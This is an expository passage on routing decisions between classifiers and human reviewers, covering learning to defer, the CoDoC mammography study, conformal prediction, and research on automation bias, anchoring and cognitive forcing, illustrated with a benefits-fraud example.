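Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma classifier that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. An ordinary reject option would send these tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the classifier's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that the ordinary reject option is a special case of their method, in which the person does equally well on every case.

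Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the training objective in a form that is easy to read. Let x be a case, y the right answer and m the person's decision. The system consists of a classifier h and a routing rule r, where r(x) = 1 means that the person decides. Training looks for the h and r that make the fewest mistakes overall, counting

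cases where r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y, plus cases where r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y.

The best possible rule sends a case to a person whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it, so the decision depends on more than the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier's confidence is 70% and caseworkers are right about 60% of similar claims, the claim stays with the classifier. If its confidence is 95% and caseworkers are right 99% of the time, the claim goes to a caseworker, provided the gain is worth her time.

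Computers cannot easily minimise a count of mistakes, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute. They add "defer" to the list of categories. Training rewards a higher score for the right category on every case, and a higher score for "defer" on cases the person judged correctly. They prove that the best solution to this substitute matches the best possible rule, though a limited model trained on limited data may fall short of that rule.

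Training requires records of the case, the right answer and the person's decision. The person's decisions are the difficult part for an agency to obtain. If caseworkers have only seen flagged claims, nobody knows how well they would judge the rest. Once the agency starts deferring, it stops collecting human decisions on the claims the classifier decides. The records also reflect the judgment of particular caseworkers, who may have left since. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar errors.

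Mozannar and Sontag tested their system with scarce human decisions. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, for which other researchers had collected about fifty human labels per test image. They simulated an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time, by drawing one of those labels at random. The system had human labels for 5,000 images and estimated where people would err on another 50,000. It reached 96.3% accuracy overall. When they trained the classifier separately and compared its confidence with the person's estimated reliability, the combination reached 95.1%, about the same as the person alone.

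Those figures also show that the person made errors more often on the images the classifier deferred than on the full set. The better system kept 52% of the images and got 99.2% of them right. For the total to come to 96.3%, the person must have been right on only about 93% of the deferred images. That is an error rate of nearly 7%, compared with about 5% on all the images.

An agency that measures its caseworkers' error rate on ordinary claims will make the same mistake, and it will cost more. Suppose caseworkers err on 10% of all claims but on 25% of those in the review band. A review then costs 7 + 20p, and the band in which it is worth its cost shrinks again, to between 0.09 and 0.33. The simulated annotator also understates the problem, because the labels came from people who had seen easy and hard images together. It doesn't measure how well a person performs after a day of only hard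 cases.

The evidence that learning to defer improves decisions about people is weak, because the first studies simulated the human decision-makers. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and trained one neural network to predict reoffending and another to play the judge. The simulated judge also received data on whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no real judge could have. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The trained system then sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either network alone. The method can therefore find a weakness that researchers have deliberately introduced, but real judges' weaknesses may be less regular.

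Routing can also treat groups unequally even when the reviewer does not. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used a classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in 24,783 tweets. It wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points, while the simulated reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the system routed tweets by comparing confidence, the combined system's gap was 45 points. With a different simulated reviewer, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the gap fell to 15 points. An agency therefore has to measure the combined system, because testing the classifier and reviewer separately does not predict how fair the combination will be.

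Later work has extended the method to several reviewers with different strengths. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists versions for regression and for several tasks at once. It also reports that some earlier training methods are not guaranteed to find a perfect combination of classifier and routing rule when one exists, even with a single expert. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that an expert who has information the classifier lacks can outperform even the best classifier that the data allow, which may be the best reason to pursue the method despite this problem.

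### CoDoC, a test on medical images

The best-known clinical test of deferral is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) explain in the preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, that hospitals often cannot alter a diagnostic system they have bought, for regulatory or commercial reasons. CoDoC therefore leaves the system unchanged and adds a small model that takes the system's confidence score as input.

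The added model learns from past cases with a score, a confirmed diagnosis and the clinicians' opinion. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the clinicians or the diagnostic system did better, and defers to the clinicians where they did. Cancers are rare in screening, and the part of the British data used to fit this model contained only 243. With so few, many different cutoffs fit equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores so that the choice of cutoffs would depend less on a few patients.

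CoDoC was tested on the mammograms of 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Recall | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Diagnostic system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
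| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with ordinary double reading and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The rounded percentages in the table imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%, or about 200 women. Either reduction would be useful.

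The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. Such a rule can help only if the score indicates which cases clinicians judge better than the AI, which some scores do not. Madras and colleagues had found a related limit in simulations, where a rule based only on the score could not adapt to a decision-maker who was unreliable about one group of people.

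CoDoC made no decisions about patients in this study. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical", and the clinicians' opinions came from records of their normal work, in which they read every mammogram. The test therefore assumes that clinicians would do equally well if they read only the deferred mammograms. A more recent meta-analysis of ways to use AI in breast screening supports the saving in labour. Roy, Sossavi and Molière found that triage consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection.

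### Short lists with a guarantee

When a classifier defers, a person takes over the whole case. If there are many categories, the classifier can instead give the person a short list of likely answers. A statistical method called conformal prediction controls how often the list includes the right answer.

Suppose a clinic's classifier gives a probability to each of ten skin conditions. The clinic takes 999 past patients with known diagnoses whose cases were not used in training. For each patient, it notes the probability the classifier gave the correct diagnosis. It sorts the 999 probabilities from highest to lowest and finds the 900th, which might be 0.15. For each new patient, the doctor sees a list of every condition with a probability of at least 0.15. The list might contain "benign mole" and "melanoma" for one patient and a single condition for the next.

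The list will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the probability the classifier assigns to her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the top 900, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces longer lists.

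The guarantee holds only on average across patients. If a rare cancer accounts for 2% of cases, the lists could omit it every time and still reach 90% overall by covering 92% of the other cases. The clinic can set a separate cutoff for each condition if it has enough past cases of each. The guarantee also stops holding when the patient population changes, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

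With only two categories, the method becomes a form of deferral. A list that contains both "fraudulent" and "honest" means only that the classifier could not exclude either, so the agency has to send the claim to the caseworker. A list can also do harm if it omits the right answer and the reader considers only the categories on it.

### Choosing cases to improve the classifier

Active learning also sends uncertain cases to a person, whose labels are then used to train the classifier. A common form, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 when there are two categories. Labels for these cases help to place the boundary between the categories, whereas the classifier would learn little from another obvious case.

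Uncertainty sampling selects the claims that would teach the classifier most, which are not always the ones where review prevents the most harm. If a caseworker has time for one more claim and must choose between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.17, uncertainty sampling picks the first. At the prices used above, reviewing that claim saves 8, because stopping it unread would cost 10 on average and a review costs 2. Reviewing the other saves more than 14, because both automatic options would cost more than 16 on average.

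The two purposes also conflict when cases resemble each other. If fifty claimants have nearly identical files, a few labels may be enough to train the classifier to handle all of them. But each claimant still risks losing a payment, and a label on someone else's file protects her only if the agency retrains the classifier before deciding her claim. An agency can use the verdicts from its review queue as training data, but it should not choose which cases to review based on their value for training. It also cannot estimate its overall error rate from a queue of uncertain cases, because that requires a sample that includes cases the classifier labeled with high confidence.

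### Deferral by language models

Many organizations classify text with large language models, which can sort messages or posts from written instructions without special training. These models do not automatically provide calibrated probabilities. Developers can read the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, or ask it to state its confidence as a number. *Act or Escalate* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated number was sometimes the better guide. It argues that researchers should measure calibration by whether the model hands the right cases to a person, given the costs, rather than by the confidence scores alone.

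*ConfTriage* (2026) corrects a language model's stated confidence before using it. The system prompts the model for the probability that a lung nodule is malignant, converts it to log-odds, and adjusts it with two numbers fitted to past cases. If the adjustment halved the log-odds, a stated 0.95 would become 0.81. Cases whose adjusted probability falls in a band around 0.5 go to a specialist classifier. The band extends equally far on either side of 0.5, but by the cost rule it should extend further towards low probabilities, because a missed cancer is normally worse than a false alarm.

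*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that judged pairs of texts and passed the ones it was unsure of to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-6. The small model returns only the probability of each verdict and costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6. With a confidence threshold fixed in advance, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new pairs, and cost 41% as much. In a live test on two other kinds of work, it matched GPT-6's accuracy.

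In Li and colleagues' tests, confidence was less useful on pairs designed to mislead a judge by their style and on prose the model had to assess without a reference answer. A cost rule cannot catch the errors a model makes confidently in such cases. The second reader was another model, so the result supports routing by confidence but does not show that a person would do as well on the cases passed on.

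*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) routes some content moderation decisions to people. It estimates how likely the language model's label is to be correct, and escalates the post when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. If a mistake costs 50 and a review costs 2, a moderator should see any post whose label has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The cost of a review is the moderator's time multiplied by the hourly wage. The cost of a mistake is the business the company expects to lose when customers leave, so removing a post unfairly adds no cost if the user stays on the platform. The calculation also assumes that moderators catch every wrong label they review.

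## Why reviewers accept wrong predictions

Cost rules for routing claims treat the caseworker's error rate as fixed, but it depends on how well she can tell a wrong flag from a right one and how much evidence she wants before she overrides a flag. She may uphold a wrong flag because nothing in the file reveals the mistake, or because she noticed something odd and let the flag stand anyway. These failures need different remedies, and psychologists have a standard way of separating them.

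### The reviewer as a detector of errors

Signal detection theory describes how people use unreliable evidence to make decisions, such as whether they heard a faint sound. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems and need to detect their errors. For a caseworker reading flags, the signal is a wrong flag and the response is an override.

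A caseworker has some doubt about the flag on each file, and she overrides the flag when her doubt passes a certain level. Wrong flags raise more doubt on average, but a correct flag can raise more doubt than a wrong one, because some fraudsters have neat accounts and some honest claimants have untidy ones. Langer and colleagues distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she detects errors, from her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

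The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d prime"). It is the distance between the average doubt for wrong flags and the average doubt for right ones, measured in standard deviations. The usual measure of response bias is the criterion, c, which is the level of doubt at which she overrides. Let H be the share of wrong flags she clears and F the share of right flags she clears by mistake. Then

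d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. When c is 0, the reviewer makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. A higher c means she needs more doubt before she overrides. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right flags.

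In the benefits example, the classifier produced 670 flags, of which 490 were wrong and 180 were right. Suppose a caseworker, Anna, clears 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. Her d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and her c is 0.22. Her colleague Ben has the same d' but is more willing to accept flags, so his c is higher, at 1.06. He clears only 50% of the wrong flags and about 2% of the right ones.

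| | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 490 | 180 | 27% | 90% |
| Anna | 98 | 162 | 62% | 81% |
| Ben | 245 | 177 | 42% | 88.5% |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling wrong flags from right ones, but Ben leaves 147 more honest claimants under suspicion and lets 15 fewer frauds through. If a wrongly stopped payment costs 20 and a missed fraud costs 100, as in the earlier cost table, Ben's reluctance to override flags costs the agency 2,940 and saves it 1,500. He would be the better reviewer only if a missed fraud cost more than 196. The right criterion for overriding a flag therefore depends on the costs of the two mistakes, and if the agency never states them, each caseworker has to choose her own criterion.

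Override rates do not reveal this difference. Ben overrides 248 flags, or 37%. Someone who cleared 37% of the flags at random would have the same override rate, but would leave precision at 27% and clear 67 frauds. To distinguish Ben from someone guessing, the agency has to find out which flags were wrong.

If a manager tells Ben to be more suspicious of the AI's flags, he may start to get the same results as Anna, who wrongly cleared 18 frauds. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a higher d', which usually means better evidence. If Anna could telephone claimants and her d' rose to 3, she could clear 90% of the wrong flags and only 4% of the right ones, giving a precision of 78% and a recall of 86%.

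Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for noticing an error: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose the classifier flagged a claim because an employer reported the same wages twice. The caseworker cannot spot the mistake if her screen shows only the total. If it shows the two reports on different pages, she may not notice that they match. If she does notice, she may still think the wages came from two jobs.

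Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs, which requires somebody to choose a standard of fairness first. Without that standard, neither the caseworker nor her manager can say whether an override was a correct detection or a false alarm. A single file may still contain no evidence of unfairness, because a pattern such as flagging self-employed people too often appears across hundreds of claims.

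### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes the two errors it produces. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she upholds a wrong flag against the evidence in the file, and an error of omission when she passes a fraudulent claim because the classifier did not flag it.

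Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had no aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the people using it missed the event more often than those without an aid. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted them.

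In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The Radiological Society of North America's announcement, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

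| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the AI and chose its suggestions themselves. This let them control the errors, but the experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with an actual product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

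The higher percentages measure the radiologists' accuracy when the AI showed them the right answer, not their unaided accuracy. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help they got from correct suggestions with the harm done by wrong ones. For example, if they would have rated half the mammograms correctly alone, about 30 points of the fall would come from wrong suggestions.

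Experience reduced the effect in mammography but did not remove it. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to remove the effect altogether. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings in each group, the lack of change among the most experienced readers is weak evidence that they are immune.

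Errors of omission are harder to see, because there is no wrong mark to dispute. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that the readers fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time.

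The gaze data suggest that the AI lowered the readers' d' as well as raising their criterion, because someone who looks at an image less collects less evidence. Sánchez treats the result as provisional because the study was small and its cases contained an unusual number of AI errors. Even so, it suggests that reviewers who check unflagged claims for missed fraud may search less thoroughly because they know the classifier passed those claims.

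Reviewers do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators identified errors by automated systems. Even the inexperienced radiologists corrected about one wrong suggestion in five. Reviewers may also have a good reason to accept a prediction. In a 2026 study of radiology residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some participants who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When participants changed only their confidence and not the rating, trust in the AI was the main reason. Only residents who look again at the image gain evidence beyond the AI's opinion.

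### Complacency under reliable automation

People check a system less when it has worked well for a long time. Researchers call this complacency. In experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in the early 1990s, people performed two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored engine gauges. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

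In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both involve paying too little attention to the evidence that would reveal an error. A complacent person doesn't check that evidence, while a person with automation bias may check it but give it too little weight.

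Complacency differs from the fatigue Bainbridge described in control-room operators watching a quiet screen, because busy people can be complacent too. A caseworker with 60 flags to read before the end of the day must divide her attention between them and calls from claimants. If earlier flags were correct, she has a reason to skim the new ones. Gaube and colleagues note that organizations can make this worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

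Complacency is a greater danger with a precise classifier than with the agency's current one. It is also a greater danger when reviewers never learn how their cases turned out, because they may then believe an unreliable system is reliable.

There is only weak evidence that warning people about automation bias reduces it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also reports inconsistent benefits from training reviewers and showing them confidence scores.

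A more recent trial, which Sánchez reviews, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases. The others received suggestions with serious errors deliberately added to three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the first group. The errors misled physicians despite their training, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

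### When errors are rare

A reliable classifier's errors are also harder to spot because they are rare, even for a reviewer who pays full attention. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching for something rare often miss it. Their participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

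After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed the low-prevalence effect mainly to a change of criterion, meaning that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target, and they gave up the search sooner. People who missed more targets also raised fewer false alarms, as Ben does, so they had not become worse at telling a target from other objects.

A reviewer of flags is looking for wrong flags, so the relevant prevalence is the share of flags that are wrong. In the benefits example that share is 73%, although only 2% of all claims are fraudulent. The caseworker reviewing flags therefore does not have a low-prevalence task, but a colleague searching the 9,330 unflagged claims for the 20 fraudulent ones does have one.

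Signal detection theory shows that a higher criterion can be sensible when errors are rare. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts both kinds equally, her best criterion is

c = ln(number of right flags ÷ number of wrong flags) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. On the current queue, with 180 right flags and 490 wrong ones, this gives Anna a c of −0.47. She would override readily, catching 94% of the wrong flags and wrongly clearing 28% of the right ones. Now suppose the agency buys a better classifier and only 5% of its flags are wrong. There are 19 right flags for every wrong one, her best c rises to 1.39, and she catches just 37% of the wrong flags. Nothing about her eyesight, diligence or files has changed.

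For every 1,000 flags from the better classifier, Anna would catch 19 of the 50 wrong ones and wrongly clear about 7 of the right ones, a net gain of about 12 correct decisions. If she kept her original criterion, she would catch 40 of the 50 wrong flags but also clear 95 real frauds. The agency might accept that if it considered a false accusation much worse than a missed fraud. Otherwise it should stop expecting her to be a strong safeguard, or give her evidence that raises her d'.

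The low-prevalence effect also makes experiments harder to interpret. Researchers usually add cancers or AI errors to a test set, since otherwise they would need thousands of readings to observe a few mistakes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists, using equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer. In the English screening data used to test CoDoC, fewer than 2% of the women had a confirmed cancer. Readers who see many cancers or many AI errors may be more alert than they would be at work. Radiologists might therefore follow a wrong suggestion more often in a clinic where the AI is almost always right than they did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the AI's error rate was 30%.

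### Anchoring on the suggested answer

When people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to move towards it, even if they know the number is unreliable. Psychologists call this anchoring. A prediction can have the same effect on a reviewer, who then corrects it by too little.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the deserved mark was easy to work out. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' piece of work, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5.

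The average distance between the teachers' own marks and the deserved mark was as follows.

| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers left a larger error if it was labelled as AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects, regions and experience, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.3 marks on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.5, so the effect is real but small. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

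Teachers' average error under either label was larger than the difference in error between the two labels. Even with a list of correct answers in front of them, teachers gave marks that were on average 1.4 to 1.9 away from the deserved mark. Accepting the suggestion outright would have put them 3 marks away. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring on the suggested mark. However, every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how far off their marks would have been without one. Some teachers may have given a weak student a few marks for effort.

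It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' beliefs about the marker's ability, and suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. But they asked about those beliefs after the teachers had chosen their marks, so a teacher who had kept a low mark may have rated the AI highly to justify it. Teachers also rated the human marker as more able than the AI on average, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to square with this explanation.

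The teachers were, on average, slightly reluctant to let an AI mark students' work (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), yet they let its harsh marks stand more than a colleague's. The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Even so, the results don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better reviewers.

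Other evidence suggests that much of what is called automation bias is a general weakness in how people take advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Having a senior colleague present the classifier's flags as their own would therefore not solve the benefits agency's problem.

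An initial label can also distort how people interpret later evidence. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged a treatment for an invented disease. An AI had labelled some patients highly sensitive to the treatment and others less sensitive, and recommended more doses for the highly sensitive group. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked moderately well in both groups. The doctors still judged it highly effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive and moderately effective for the others.

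In the other experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors still failed to notice that the labels were wrong, and did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study. Viñas attributes this to a "causal illusion", in which people believe that one event causes another when it does not. The task was artificial, and doctors who constantly adjust treatments may notice more. But the result casts doubt on the hope that reviewers will learn which predictions were wrong just by seeing what happens afterwards. For example, a caseworker who has upheld a flag may read a claimant's late reply as evasion, when she would have blamed the post if the classifier had not flagged the claim.

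### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also override predictions that are right. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one form of this "algorithm aversion". People who had seen a forecasting algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely than others to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithmic aversion as the opposite of automation bias.

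In signal detection terms, aversion is a criterion set too low. Suppose a third caseworker, Dan, has the same d' as Anna and Ben but distrusts the classifier, with a c of −1. He clears 98% of the wrong flags and 48% of the right ones. This leaves 10 wrong flags and 94 right ones, so precision reaches 90%, but recall falls to 47%. An agency that judged its staff by precision alone would consider Dan its best reviewer, although he clears 86 of the 180 flagged frauds.

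Radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also rejected correct suggestions, a result that has been less noticed. When the suggested category was correct, a wrong answer meant that the radiologist had rejected it. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and corrected almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists rejected about 18% of the correct suggestions but corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, so their disagreement was a much better sign that the suggestion was wrong. Not all of these rejections were aversion, because a radiologist can disagree about a mammogram without distrusting the machine.

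Distrust is also hard to separate from confidence in one's own first idea. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without access, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested several explanations, including that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their initial diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but tested none of these. If physicians did stick to their initial diagnoses, then cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record a judgement before they see the prediction, could anchor them to that judgement instead of to the prediction.

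## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A benefits agency can change what a caseworker sees on her screen more easily than how she thinks. It decides whether she sees the AI's prediction before or after forming her own view, whether a colleague reads the same file, and what appears beside the prediction. Each choice is meant to prevent a particular mistake, and experiments support some choices much better than others.

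### The order of work

If the prediction comes first, the caseworker opens a file labelled "suspect", reads the evidence once, and upholds or clears the flag. A correct prediction may draw her attention to something she would have missed, so this order should reduce oversights. It does nothing to prevent anchoring, because she has not formed her own view when she sees the prediction.

If the reviewer judges first, she reads the file and records "honest" or "suspect" before she sees the prediction, and may then change her answer. This should reduce the number of wrong predictions she accepts, but she has to look again at every file on which she and the classifier disagree.

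In independent double review, two readers judge the same file without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles disagreements. This should remove many of the mistakes that only one reader makes. The classifier can replace one of the two readers.

Suppose the caseworkers and the classifier are each right on 80% of files, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them will disagree on 32 of every 100 files.

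| Arrangement | Human work per 100 files |
|---|---|
| Prediction first | 100 readings |
| Own judgement, then prediction | 100 readings and 32 second looks |
| Caseworker and classifier separately, another caseworker settling disagreements | 132 readings |
| Two caseworkers separately, a third settling disagreements | 232 readings |

Both forms of double review get about 90 files right. The first two readers agree on the right answer for 64, and the person who settles the other 32 gets about 26 of them right. Using the classifier as one reader reduces the number of human readings by 43%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applied this rule to six real datasets, including medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. The rule reduced the number of human decisions by 28–44% and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people.

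Nobody checks the files on which the first two readers agree, and in the example they agree on the wrong answer for four files. If the caseworker misjudges half of the files that the classifier gets wrong, that number rises to ten and overall accuracy falls to 86%. If the disputed files are also harder, and the person settling them is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 82%, barely better than a single reader's. Shared mistakes are likely when a classifier was trained on past decisions by the same caseworkers.

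### Hiding the prediction

The caseworker cannot judge a claim before she knows the prediction if her queue contains only flagged claims. To hide the prediction, the agency has to mix in unflagged ones. Adding one for each of its 670 flags would double her reading and cut the share of fraudulent claims in her queue from 27% to about 14%, which might make her slower to suspect fraud. The extra readings are not wasted if the agency also uses them as an audit sample.

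A prediction can also influence a reviewer through the list of cases waiting for her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read all of those in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because doubtful cases were easier to discuss when everyone had used the same viewer. The prediction thus determined which software they would use for an examination before they opened it, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis as a result.

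### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing uses a rule or design feature to interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Before designers applied the idea to AI, doctors used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. One form is asking the reviewer for a judgement before showing the AI's prediction.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants had to click to see its suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then revise. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

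| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong predictions, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging from the figures, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't support answering first over the other two.

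The evidence that people dislike being made to think is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction might therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

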